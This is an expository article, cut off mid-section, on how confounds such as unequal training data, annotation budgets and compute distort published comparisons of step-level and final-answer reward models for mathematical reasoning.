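# Experimental confounds in comparing step-level and final-answer supervision

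## What is compared, and what counts as a confound

Large language models solve mathematics problems by writing out a chain of steps that ends in an answer. Developers can improve these models with two kinds of feedback. Final-answer supervision, also called outcome supervision, is feedback only on whether the final answer is right. Step-level supervision, also called process supervision, is feedback on whether each reasoning step is correct. It usually costs more because a person or a program has to judge every step, so laboratories want to know whether it produces better results. The results of published comparisons conflict, partly because the two arms of a study (the two versions it compares) often differ in more than the type of supervision.

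A made-up problem shows what the labels look like. A garden is 3 metres wide and twice as long as it is wide; how many metres of fence go around it? The right answer is 18, two widths plus two lengths. Suppose a model writes this:

| Step in the model's solution | Step-level label | Final-answer label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The length is 2 × 3 = 6 metres. | correct | |
| 2. The fence is length times width, 6 × 3 = 18 metres. | incorrect | |
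| 3. The answer is 18. | incorrect, or no label | correct |

The model has worked out the area, which happens to be the same number as the perimeter. Researchers call a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning a false positive. Real examples tend to be messier. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one in which a model doubles a daily count of face masks because "there are 2 days in a day", and so arrives at the correct total. The paper also measures how common false positives are, using trace error, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step.

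The third row of the table differs between studies. Uesato and colleagues count every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, label no steps after the first wrong one.

### From labels to scores

Many of the comparisons use the labels to train a second model, a reward model, that scores solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) trains on one right-or-wrong label per solution and scores the whole solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an influential early ORM, which they called a "verifier", in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A process reward model (PRM) trains on step labels and scores each step.

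Both usually train by cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the score agrees with the label and grows steeply when it confidently disagrees. In the form that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, give, the losses for one solution are

$$L_{\text{ORM}} = -\left[\,y \log f(x) + (1-y)\log(1-f(x))\,\right]$$

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\left[\,z_t \log f(x_{1:t}) + (1-z_t)\log(1-f(x_{1:t}))\,\right]$$

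Here $x$ is the problem with its full solution, $x_{1:t}$ is the problem with the first $t$ steps, and $f$ is the reward model's score, between 0 and 1. The label $y$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $z_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sum stops at $T'$, which is the first incorrect step, or the last step if there is no mistake.

Suppose both reward models initially score the garden solution 0.9 everywhere. The ORM's loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11, and training raises the score slightly. The PRM's loss is 0.11 on step 1 and 2.30 on step 2, an average of 1.20, and training on the same text lowers the score of step 2.

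An ORM can make many predictions per solution, just as a PRM does. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues makes one after every token (a word or piece of a word), with the same target throughout the solution. Some PRMs, in turn, are trained without judgements of steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) label a step by having a model finish the solution eight times from that point, and they count the step as good if any of the eight reaches the right answer. This label, called a Monte Carlo step label, comes entirely from final answers. It would probably count step 2 of the garden solution as good, since anyone continuing from "18 metres" will answer 18. A study that compares a PRM with an ORM therefore doesn't necessarily compare step-level supervision with final-answer supervision. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) make the same distinction in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*,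 and use "ORM" and "PRM" only for ways of building a reward model, whatever feedback went into the data.

Two other models appear in every such study. The generator writes the solutions that people or programs label, rank or improve. The backbone is the pretrained model that developers fine-tune into the reward model. The two can come from the same model family or be unrelated.

The usual test of a reward model is best-of-N. The generator writes N solutions to a test problem, the reward model scores them, and the researchers grade the final answer of the highest-scoring one. A PRM also needs a rule for combining its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. The standard baseline is majority voting, which uses no reward model and returns the most common final answer. If five attempts at the garden problem end in 9, 9, 9,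 18 and 18, majority voting returns 9, and best-of-5 returns 18 if either of the last two gets the top score. One of those two may well be the false positive. Best-of-N would still count it as a success, so correctly rejecting bad reasoning improves a PRM's result on this measure only if it also leads to more right answers.

### Two test sets and a puzzle

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 7,500 of them for training. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They cover seven subjects and five levels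 of difficulty, and a program can grade them by comparing the final answer with the key.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, found similar final-answer error on GSM8K with either kind of supervision. When a reward model chose among samples from the same fine-tuned generator, the error was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a clear advantage for the PRM on MATH, where their best PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems. They attribute the apparent conflict to having used far more supervision. But they also used a stronger base model and harder problems, and the two results alone cannot show which of these differences mattered.

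### The quantity that a comparison should measure

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat questions of this sort as questions about cause and effect. They define the effect of a change as the expected result of a training recipe with the change, minus the expected result of the same recipe without it. Applied here, that gives the process advantage:

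$$\Delta(R) = E[m \mid R, \text{step labels}] - E[m \mid R, \text{final-answer labels}]$$

The recipe $R$ is everything the arms have to share, including the backbone, generator, training solutions, ranking rule and test problems. The measure $m$ might be best-of-N accuracy or trace error, with the sign of trace error reversed because lower is better. The expectation averages over random seeds and sampling.

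Now let the step-level arm use recipe $A$ and the final-answer arm use recipe $B$. The gap that the study reports splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta(A) + \big(E[m \mid A, \text{final-answer labels}] - E[m \mid B, \text{final-answer labels}]\big)$$

The bracketed term is the contribution of whatever else differed. Computing it requires the score of final-answer supervision under recipe $A$, but researchers typically have not run that arm.

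Jia and colleagues analyze such a matched pair theoretically. Both arms get the same solutions, but one gets a reward for each step and the other gets only the total. They prove that learning from totals is no harder statistically, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, as long as the data cover the relevant steps well enough. This is an argument against assuming that step labels must work better, but it has two limits. Their error bound grows with the number of steps to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of solutions, so going from four steps to ten takes about 16 times as much data to keep the guarantee equally tight, other terms being equal. The proof also assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards. The garden solution does not fit that assumption, because its final-answer label is perfect although one of its steps is wrong.

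### Treatment, confound and limit on generalisation

The treatment is the information that step labels inherently add, which is mostly the location of the error. For a ten-step solution, a final-answer label distinguishes two cases (right and wrong), while a label that marks the first mistake distinguishes eleven (no mistake, or a first mistake at any of the ten steps). If a PRM does better because of this information, that gain is the process advantage, and a study should not control for it.

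False positives are harder to classify as confound or treatment. These are solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which step labels catch but an answer key misses. Lightman and colleagues list them among the "confounding factors" in their own main comparison, and leave open whether the resulting harm to an ORM should count against outcome supervision. That depends on how final-answer supervision is defined. If it means checking only the final answer, false positives are part of the treatment. But someone who wants to measure how much it helps to know where an error is, in a field where graders seldom pass bad reasoning, has good reason to remove them.

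A confound is a difference between the arms, other than the kind of supervision, that could cause the measured gap, such as more training solutions or a better backbone in one arm. König and colleagues treat this as a matter of internal validity, which is whether an estimate reflects a real causal effect. Machine learning research has long been weak in this area. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes papers that make many changes at once without proper ablation studies (experiments that remove the changes one at a time), even though a single change sometimes produced the whole gain.

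The extra difference between two arms can look small, as it does in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small language model on GSM8K by reinforcement learning and reached 63.73% accuracy with step rewards, against 53.75% with final-answer rewards. They held the learning rate, batch size and other training settings constant. But their step reward checks each calculation against the human-written solution that comes with the problem, and it penalizes responses more than one and a half times as long as that solution. The final-answer reward does neither. One can defend the use of written solutions as part of the treatment, since step labels need some source, but the length penalty is a separate change. It may explain little of the accuracy gap, since the model trained with step rewards still wrote longer solutions than the other model, but checking this would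 require a run without the penalty or with it in both arms.

With a limit on generalisation, unlike a confound, the process advantage is real for the problems studied but may be larger, smaller or absent elsewhere. König and colleagues call this a matter of external validity. Lee and colleagues trained ORMs and PRMs under a common protocol and found that the PRM did better in mathematics, while the two were about level across 14 subjects that included law and other non-mathematical fields. That does not make the mathematics result wrong. However, the comparison between the two settings is itself confounded, because people wrote the step labels for mathematics and a language model wrote those for the other subjects. Lee and colleagues suspect that noise in the automatic labels accounts for part of the PRM's lost advantage.

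The DeepMind and OpenAI results might differ for this reason, with no confound in either. Wang and colleagues, who trained their ORM and PRM on the same sampled solutions, saw a larger gain from the PRM on MATH than on GSM8K, and suggest that an ORM misses less on GSM8K because its solutions are shorter. With one generator, accuracy rose from 91.8% with the ORM to 93.2% with the PRM on GSM8K, and from 40.4% to 44.5% on MATH. But the PRM removed a larger share of the remaining errors on GSM8K (about 17%) than on MATH (about 7%), so a claim that the process advantage is bigger on hard problems should specify how it measures that advantage.

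### How a confound creates a gap or hides one

In an invented example where the only confound is the number of training solutions, a reward model trained on final-answer labels reaches 60% accuracy with 10,000 solutions and 65% with 40,000.

| True process advantage | Step-level arm | Final-answer arm | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40,000 solutions, 65% | 10,000 solutions, 60% | 5 points |
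| 5 points | 10,000 solutions, 65% | 40,000 solutions, 65% | 0 points |

The study reports a win for step labels in the upper row, where they add nothing, and a tie in the lower row, where they add five points at any data size. A null result therefore needs the same scrutiny as a positive one. The direction of the imbalance also matters, because a handicap cannot explain a win by the arm that had it.

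### What "equal" can mean

The obvious remedy is to make the arms equal, which requires choosing what to equalize. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 7.1 steps per solution in one benchmark for reward models and 13.4 in another. A solution with a label on every step therefore has several times as many labels as one with a label only on its final answer. For 1,000 solutions of seven steps each, the choices are as follows.

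| Held equal | Step-level arm | Final-answer arm | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 1,000 solutions, 7,000 labels | 1,000 solutions, 1,000 labels | What does the extra information in step labels add? |
| Labels | 1,000 solutions, 7,000 labels | 7,000 solutions, 7,000 labels | Which label is worth more, one for one? |
| Human labour | 1,000 solutions | no fixed limit, if an answer key exists | How should a laboratory spend its annotation budget? |
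| Computing, with Monte Carlo step labels | 1,000 solutions | about 25,000 solutions | What is the best use of the same machines? |

The last row follows from the method of Wang and colleagues. If completions keep to the original seven-step length, generating eight from each of the first six steps adds 168 steps of text, equivalent to 24 more solutions for every one labeled. A final-answer arm with the same total compute could use all of that extra generation to produce new solutions.

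The comparison in the labour row depends on whether there is an answer key. In mathematics, a program can check final answers against a key with almost no human labour, so holding labour equal greatly favours final-answer supervision. Lightman and colleagues point out that without a key, a person has to look for a solution's first mistake before judging the solution correct, which is the same work as labelling its steps up to that point. In such a field, holding labour equal is nearly the same as holding the number of solutions equal.

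## Unequal annotation budgets

The ranking of two reward models can reverse depending on which budget the researchers hold equal. In a hypothetical example, suppose a PRM and an ORM each train on 10,000 six-step solutions, and the PRM picks the right answer 3 percentage points more often. Suppose also that each doubling of the ORM's training set raises its accuracy by 1 point, and that a solution with automatic step labels takes 21 times as much generated text as one with an answer label (derived below).

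| Budget held equal | Solutions for the PRM | Solutions for the ORM | ORM's gain from extra solutions | PRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 points | 3.0 points |
| Labels | 10,000 | 60,000 | 2.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Generated text | 10,000 | 210,000 | 4.4 points | −1.4 points |

In general, if $a$ is the PRM's lead at equal numbers of solutions, $s$ is the ORM's gain per doubling of its data, and $c$ is the cost of a step-labelled solution relative to an answer-labelled one, the PRM wins at equal cost when

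$$a > s \log_2 c$$

Most comparisons report something close to $a$, but $s$ matters just as much and is harder to find. If an ORM has stopped improving with more data, $s$ is zero and the PRM's lead remains however one measures the annotation budgets.

### Human step labels added to an ORM

Uesato and colleagues did not equalize any of these budgets. Their fine-tuned generator wrote 96 solutions to each of 7,118 GSM8K training problems, about 683,000 solutions, and a program checked the final answers. The ORM learned to predict, after every step, whether the solution's final answer was right. For the PRM, people read 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with the reference solution in front of them, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Each judgement determined the label of every step in that solution, so 1,560 judgements produced 9,856 step labels.

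| | ORM | What the PRM had in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | about 683,000 | 1,560 |
| Labels | about 683,000 answer checks | 9,856 step labels |
| Human judgements of model solutions | none | 1,560, plus duplicates and discarded work |

Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualification test. The team later discarded the ratings of four of them, about a fifth of the labelled data, because those ratings disagreed too often with other people's.

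The right-hand column includes the words "in addition" because Uesato and colleagues, who had few human labels, initialised the PRM with the ORM's trained weights. They then trained it on the step labels at a twentieth of the ORM's learning rate. The comparison is therefore between an ORM and the same ORM after further training on some human labels. It estimates what those labels add to a large supply of answer checks, which is different from the process advantage. *Athena* (2025), a paper on reward models for problems that combine text and images, provides some independent evidence that the starting point matters. It reports that PRMs improve when they start from an ORM trained on many answer-level labels, and likens the ORM stage to pre-training.

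The ORM had a final-answer error of 14.8% and the PRM 14.1%, a difference of about nine of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Majority voting on the same generator's samples had an error of 22.3%, so the answer checks accounted for 7.5 points of the improvement and the human labels for the remaining 0.7.

Trace error shows a similar pattern. It was 11.4% with majority voting, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. Two raters measured it by reading 200 right-answer solutions from each system, so the two reward models differed by about two solutions. The raters disagreed on far more solutions than that. Trace error was 0.6% for the ORM and 0.5% for the PRM if both raters had to find a mistake, and 8.3% and 6.5% if one rater was enough. Across the evaluation, raters agreed on whether a whole solution was sound 87% of the time, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance.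 Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The PRM may well have the lower trace error, but these ratings aren't reliable enough to establish that.

The PRM and ORM nearly tied on final answers. The PRM had all the ORM's data and more, so a shortage of answer-labelled data cannot be what held it back. The near tie is decent evidence that 1,560 human-labelled solutions add little to a well-trained ORM on grade-school problems, but we can infer much less from it about what 100,000 would add. To get the most from their annotators, Uesato and colleagues also took the labelled solutions only from problems that majority voting had got wrong, and it is unclear whether this helped or hurt on ordinary test problems.

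The human step labels may also have added little to what the ORM had already learned from answer labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, more often than they matched the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

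Outside GSM8K, the human labels may even have hurt performance. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, which neither reward model had trained on, final-answer error was 65.4% with the ORM, 67.7% with the PRM, and 67.6% with majority voting. The difference between the reward models is about 15 problems, too few to support a firm conclusion. If the ORM were also trained further on the same 1,560 solutions, at the same low learning rate but with their final-answer labels, any remaining gap would come from the step labels and not from extra training on hard problems.

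Uesato and colleagues also measure supervision in tokens. A final answer takes 1 to 4 tokens per question, while a worked solution takes hundreds. They make this comparison for training the generator, where learning from answers alone led to nearly the same final-answer error as imitating worked solutions (23.5% against 22.3% with majority voting). If a worked solution takes 200 tokens, the full training set needs about 1.4 million tokens of worked solutions but at most 28,000 tokens of answers.

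This is a fair measure of how much people have to write, but it doesn't carry over to reward models. Marking the first mistake in a solution also takes only a token or so, and the effort goes into reading the solution. The ORM also depended on human step-by-step work, because it learned from samples produced by a generator that had been trained on GSM8K's written solutions. Both arms relied on that work, so it doesn't distort the gap between them, but the ORM's 14.8% is not the result of final-answer supervision alone.

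### What automatic step labels cost

Monte Carlo step labels replace the human reader with computing. The earlier count for a seven-step solution, 24 solutions' worth of extra text, is one case of a general formula. Let a solution have $K$ steps, with $n$ completions after each step except the last, which the answer check already labels. A completion that starts after step $t$ then adds $K-t$ steps. Measured in solution-lengths (the amount of text in one full solution), the extra text is

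$$\frac{n}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K-1}(K-t) = \frac{n(K-1)}{2}$$

*Math-Shepherd* uses eight completions per step, so labeling a six-step solution takes 8 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 120 extra steps. That is 20 times the length of the solution, or 21 times counting the solution itself. The extra text grows to 40 times the solution's length at 11 steps, so step labels require the most generated text on the long problems where people most expect them to help.

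Generated text is only part of the bill, though, because someone also has to train the reward model. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter of the model, and training on it takes about 6. *Math-Shepherd* used a 7-billion-parameter model for its completions but a 70-billion-parameter backbone for its GSM8K reward models. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model also writes the original solution. In billions of operations per token of solution length, the costs for one six-step solution are then:

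| | Answer label | Monte Carlo step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solution | 14 | 14 |
| Writing the completions | 0 | 280 |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model on it | 420 | 420 |
| Total | 434 | 714 |

The ratio is now 1.6 instead of 21, and in the invented example the PRM would lead by 2.3 points at equal budget instead of trailing by 1.4. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the training figure would be only 42 and the ratio would be 6. These figures are rough, and they probably understate the difference in machine time, because hardware usually performs fewer operations per second when generating than when training. Still, the budget confound appears to be worst when the reward model is small, the solutions are long and there are many completions.

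### Same solutions, different labelling bills

For *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained the ORM and the PRM on the same solutions with the same backbone. They then tested both with best-of-256 selection, averaging results over three sets of samples and using a 500-problem subset for MATH.

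| Generator | Test problems | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | PRM's lead over ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 1.4 points |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.9 points |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 0.7 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 4.1 points |
| LLemma-34B | MATH | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 2.3 points |
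| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 1.7 points |

The PRM led in all six comparisons. The two arms had equal budgets for solutions and human labour, since both needed only an answer key, but the PRM used more computing because only its labels required completions. *Math-Shepherd* acknowledges that completions demand a lot of computing, but says they still cost much less than human annotation. That is a good reason to prefer them to human step labels, but it doesn't help someone choose between step labels and more answer checks.

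It is unclear whether the ORM would have caught up if it had received the same amount of computing in the form of extra solutions. On MATH it had room to improve, since it did slightly worse than majority voting with two of the three generators. *Math-Shepherd* varied the amount of training data and found the PRM about 4 points ahead when both models had 10,000 training examples. It also suggests that the PRM has a higher ceiling. If the ORM's performance does level off below the PRM's, extra solutions would not close the gap. But the paper compares models trained on equal amounts of data, while a test with equal generation budgets would compare a PRM trained on 10,000 solutions with an ORM trained on 200,000 or more.

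Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024), a separate team at Google and the University of California, San Diego, came closer to such a test in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. They used nearly the same labelling method, but labelled each step with the share of completions that succeeded instead of reducing it to good or bad. Because each solution yields one label per step for the PRM but only one for the ORM, they generated more answer-labelled solutions for the ORM. The PRM still scored higher, by 0.67 points on GSM8K and 4.16 points on MATH, averaged over five training runs.

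The adjustment accounts for the number of labels but not the computation used to produce them. GSM8K solutions averaged 4.5 steps, with 32 completions per step, and MATH solutions averaged 11 steps, with 8 completions per step. Matching the number of labels exactly would require 4.5 times as many solutions for the ORM as for the PRM on GSM8K, and 11 times as many on MATH. Matching the amount of generated text would require about 57 times as many on GSM8K and 41 times as many on MATH.

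The larger allowance probably would not have changed the result on MATH. The ORM did best there after a fifth of one pass through its training data and got worse after that, so $s$ appears to have been zero or negative in that recipe. Zihan Wang and colleagues found that the PRM still beat the ORM when they used only its score for the last step, whose label is just the answer check, which is another sign that the ORM was not simply short of data. They suggest that learning from many partial solutions makes the model generalise better.

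Two things limit how far this result generalizes. On MATH, the reward models were smaller than the generator and both performed worse than majority voting, so there would have been little reason to use either. The PRM's lead also depended on a ranking rule that favours high step scores. It did worse than the ORM under the product and the minimum, the two rules that Lightman and colleagues had considered.

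Automatic step labels also take less computing than they used to. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, look for the first mistake by binary search. Their program has a model complete a wrong solution from its midpoint several times. If any completion reaches the right answer, the mistake is probably in the second half; otherwise it is probably in the first. The program then splits that half and repeats. At eight completions per round, a solution in 16 pieces needs four rounds, or 32 completions, while labelling every piece but the last would take 120. The program also keeps the completions and searches them for mistakes. With the same computing, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 by the older method, a 75-fold improvement. If the same improvement applied to the six-step example,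 labelling would take about 0.3 solution-lengths of computing instead of 20, and the objection about computing would nearly disappear.

However, they did not use the saving to compare step labels with answer labels. Their main results compare PRMs trained on different sets of step labels. With Gemini Pro as the generator and votes weighted by the PRM's scores, accuracy on the MATH subset was 69.4% with labels from their method and 67.2% with labels they made using the older method. Plain majority voting also reached 67.2%. The table does not include an ORM trained on the same budget.

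### Step scores without step labels

The strongest challenge to paying for step labels comes from reward models that score steps although nobody labelled any. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, take two copies of a language model, freeze one as a reference and train the other on answer labels. The score of a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the trained copy finds it than the reference does. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the score splits into one term per step:

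$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, $y_t$ is step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, set to 0.05. In the garden problem, the model confused area with perimeter. If the trained copy assigns step 1 twice the probability that the reference does, that step scores 0.05 × log 2, about 0.035. If it assigns the mistaken step 2 a quarter of the reference's probability, that step scores −0.069. Training adjusts only the total and never compares the individual step scores with anything, so a low score for step 2 has to come from other solutions in which the same confusion led to a wrong answer. The garden solution itself reached the correct answer, 18,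 so training on it pushes step 2's score up.

Yuan and colleagues call this an implicit PRM. They prove that the sum of the step scores up to any point equals a kind of average, weighted towards high values, of the scores the model would give to every possible completion from there. Monte Carlo labelling estimates a similar average by sampling, so the theorem gives some reason to hope that sampling is unnecessary. But the identity holds for any pair of models, including untrained ones, so experiments are needed to find out whether the step scores are any good.

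In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. Yuan and colleagues trained several versions of the implicit PRM and their own version of *Math-Shepherd* on these solutions. They then ran best-of-N on the 500-problem MATH subset with three generators and N at 4, 16 and 64. Averaged over these nine settings, accuracy was 50.4% for the best implicit PRM and 47.8% for the *Math-Shepherd* version.

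The implicit PRM and the *Math-Shepherd* version trained on the same problems and solutions, although the abstract says the implicit PRM outperformed the other with less than 1/38 of the training data. That ratio compares the arithmetic operations used to collect the data and train each model, which were up to 38.8 times higher for the *Math-Shepherd* version. Yuan and colleagues also estimate that ten-step solutions need 80 times as many samples with step labels as without. This estimate treats every completion as a full solution and includes completions from the last step; by the formula above, the extra text is 36 times the length of the solution.

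The comparison held solutions equal and gave the step-level arm far more computing, so the larger budget can't explain why that arm lost, but other differences can. The best implicit PRM, which led by 2.6 points, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. With cross-entropy on single solutions, which is closer to how *Math-Shepherd* trains, the average was 48.4%, a lead of only 0.6 points. Most of the advantage therefore came with the change of training objective. Yuan and colleagues also left out an ordinary ORM trained on the same solutions. The ORMs in their results are public models that other teams trained on other data.

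Yuan and colleagues added step labels to the finished implicit PRM in a second round of training, and the average over the nine settings fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. This comparison tests the value of step labels more directly than the headline result does, because the scoring method stays the same and only the added information changes. They caution that noise in the labels or a poor choice of training method could have hidden a benefit.

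The implicit PRM also moves some of the computation from training to use, since scoring a solution takes two models. Generating solutions and selecting an answer took about 50% longer in total than with an ordinary reward model when the generator was small, and about 10% longer when it had 70 billion parameters. Leaving out the reference model at test time made little difference to accuracy, so the extra computation may be avoidable.

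*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim with a larger margin. Sun, Liu and colleagues replaced every step label in the public *Math-Shepherd* solutions with the label of the solution's final answer. They tested their model on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score, which combines accuracy on these two tasks, was 53.0, against 28.9 for a PRM trained on the original step labels.

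The ablation suggests that the 24-point gap comes from two additions *FreePRM* makes to ordinary training, rather than from the labels. It adds a third output, used at random during training, that lets the model withhold judgement on a doubtful step, and it gives the last step more weight. Trained on a fifth of the data, the model scored 28.5 without these additions and 49.1 with them. The PRM trained on step labels had neither. Without the additions, answer labels and Monte Carlo step labels performed about equally well, although the answer-labelled model had less data. A PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K scored 56.5, so good step labels may still help on this task.

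*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) takes a less favourable view of answer labels, describing step-value estimation from these labels alone as more data-efficient but less accurate than Monte Carlo estimation. This is compatible with the more favourable view if the extra accuracy of Monte Carlo estimation is real but too small to justify the extra data.

### Counting cost in recent work

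Papers from 2025 and 2026 give more attention to annotation budgets, mostly to choose among kinds of step label. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) selects the solutions about which a PRM is most uncertain, from a pool of more than a million, and has a strong reasoning model label only those. It measures annotation in generated tokens, which allows a direct comparison with *Math-Shepherd* and two later labelling methods. The paper reports 75.0% on ProcessBench with 6% of the annotation tokens. All the methods in that comparison produce step labels, so it shows how far the tokens needed for step labels can be reduced, but not whether the same budget would help more if spent on checking final answers.

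*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) goes further and builds cost into the measure. Its relative efficiency is the quality of a method divided by its labelling time, relative to the same ratio for a baseline:

$$\text{RelEff}(m \mid b) = \frac{Q_m / C_m}{Q_b / C_b}$$

Quality $Q$ can be accuracy on the MATH subset or a score on a benchmark such as ProcessBench. The measure works tolerably for methods with similar labelling times, but when the times differ greatly it favours the faster one almost regardless of quality. By this measure, a method that reaches 44% after one hour of labelling is 9.6 times as efficient as one that reaches 46% after ten hours, even if majority voting already reaches 43% without any labelling. Answer labels take almost no labelling time when there is a key, so even a useless ORM would score higher than every PRM.

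Budgets can also become unequal after labelling. Lee and colleagues trained some generative reward models, which write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. For training data, they had a language model write such checks and kept only those whose verdicts agreed with the labels. A check for the ORM has to get only one verdict right, while a check for the PRM has to get every step right up to the first mistake. In mathematics this left similar amounts of training data, 34,286 checks for the ORM and 35,666 for the PRM. Across the 14 subjects it left 171,780 for the ORM and only 94,156 for the PRM, and the generative ORM did best while the generative PRM was not competitive. Lee and colleagues blame the filter, mainly because it changed the mix of short and long solutions. The smaller training set could also have contributed, and training the ORM on only 94,156 checks would show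 by how much.

For automatic labels, a plot of accuracy against total compute, with a curve for each kind of supervision, is more informative than any single ratio. Yuan and colleagues drew one for their implicit PRMs and their version of *Math-Shepherd*, with several data sizes for each. Adding a curve for an ordinary ORM would supply the missing value of $s$. The ORM would be trained on the same problems, with the compute for completions used to generate extra solutions instead.

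## Training solutions that differ in number and selection

The best-known result in favour of step-level supervision comes from comparing two reward models trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned a PRM and an ORM from GPT-4, and had a GPT-4 generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH test problems. The PRM's top-scoring solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's and 69.6% for majority voting.

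Both reward models started from the same pretrained model and ranked the same test solutions, but their training data had much less in common. The PRM trained on PRM800K, a set of human step labels that OpenAI released with the paper.

| | PRM | ORM |
|---|---|---|
| Training solutions | 75,000 | 100 per problem, or 1.2 million if they covered the same 12,000 problems |
| Labels | about 800,000 step labels from people | one automatic answer check per solution |
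| Choice of solutions | mostly wrong answers that an earlier PRM had scored highly | random samples from the generator |
| Passes through the data | two | one |

The two training sets do not overlap. Lightman and colleagues call them "not directly comparable" and describe each as their best attempt with that form of supervision. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says the same results show that the PRM is "much more reliable" and doesn't mention the difference in training data.

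The comparison is fair as a test of the best effort at each method. But an estimate of the advantage of process supervision has to correct for two differences in the training data. The ORM was trained on more solutions, which favours the ORM, and the PRM on more carefully chosen ones, which favours the PRM.

### Choosing solutions that fool the model

In the first of two phases, OpenAI's labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and the solution then continued from a step they had approved. Most of these solutions ended in the right answer, but the work was slow and the labels were repetitive. This phase supplied only about 5% of PRM800K.

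In the second phase the generator wrote whole solutions, and the team used active learning, a method in which the current model helps to choose the examples that people label next. Each of ten rounds went as follows:

1. The generator wrote a batch of solutions to each problem.
2. A program compared their final answers with the answer key.
3. The current PRM scored the solutions, and the team sent the highest-scoring wrong-answer ones to the labellers.
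4. The labellers marked each step, stopping at the first incorrect one.
5. The team retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

Suppose the PRM gives every step of a ten-step solution a 0.98 probability of being correct, so the product of the step scores is 0.82. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step is almost certainly wrong too, so the PRM has missed a mistake that a labeller can locate. Another wrong solution might have the same scores except for 0.05 on step four, which lowers the product to 0.04. The PRM has probably found that mistake already, so training on a human label for it would improve the PRM little.

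This method changed the makeup of the dataset considerably, as Lightman and colleagues report:

| | First phase | Second phase | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the right final answer | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Although most solutions in PRM800K are wrong, most of their steps are right. The selection method depends on the answer key, so the step-level arm also used final-answer feedback to decide which solutions people should read.

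### How much selection helped

The team could not afford to collect a second set of human labels on randomly chosen solutions. Lightman (2023) explained in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk for OpenAI's forum, that they did not know whether selection had helped, so they tested it on much smaller models, using the large PRM instead of people to label solutions.

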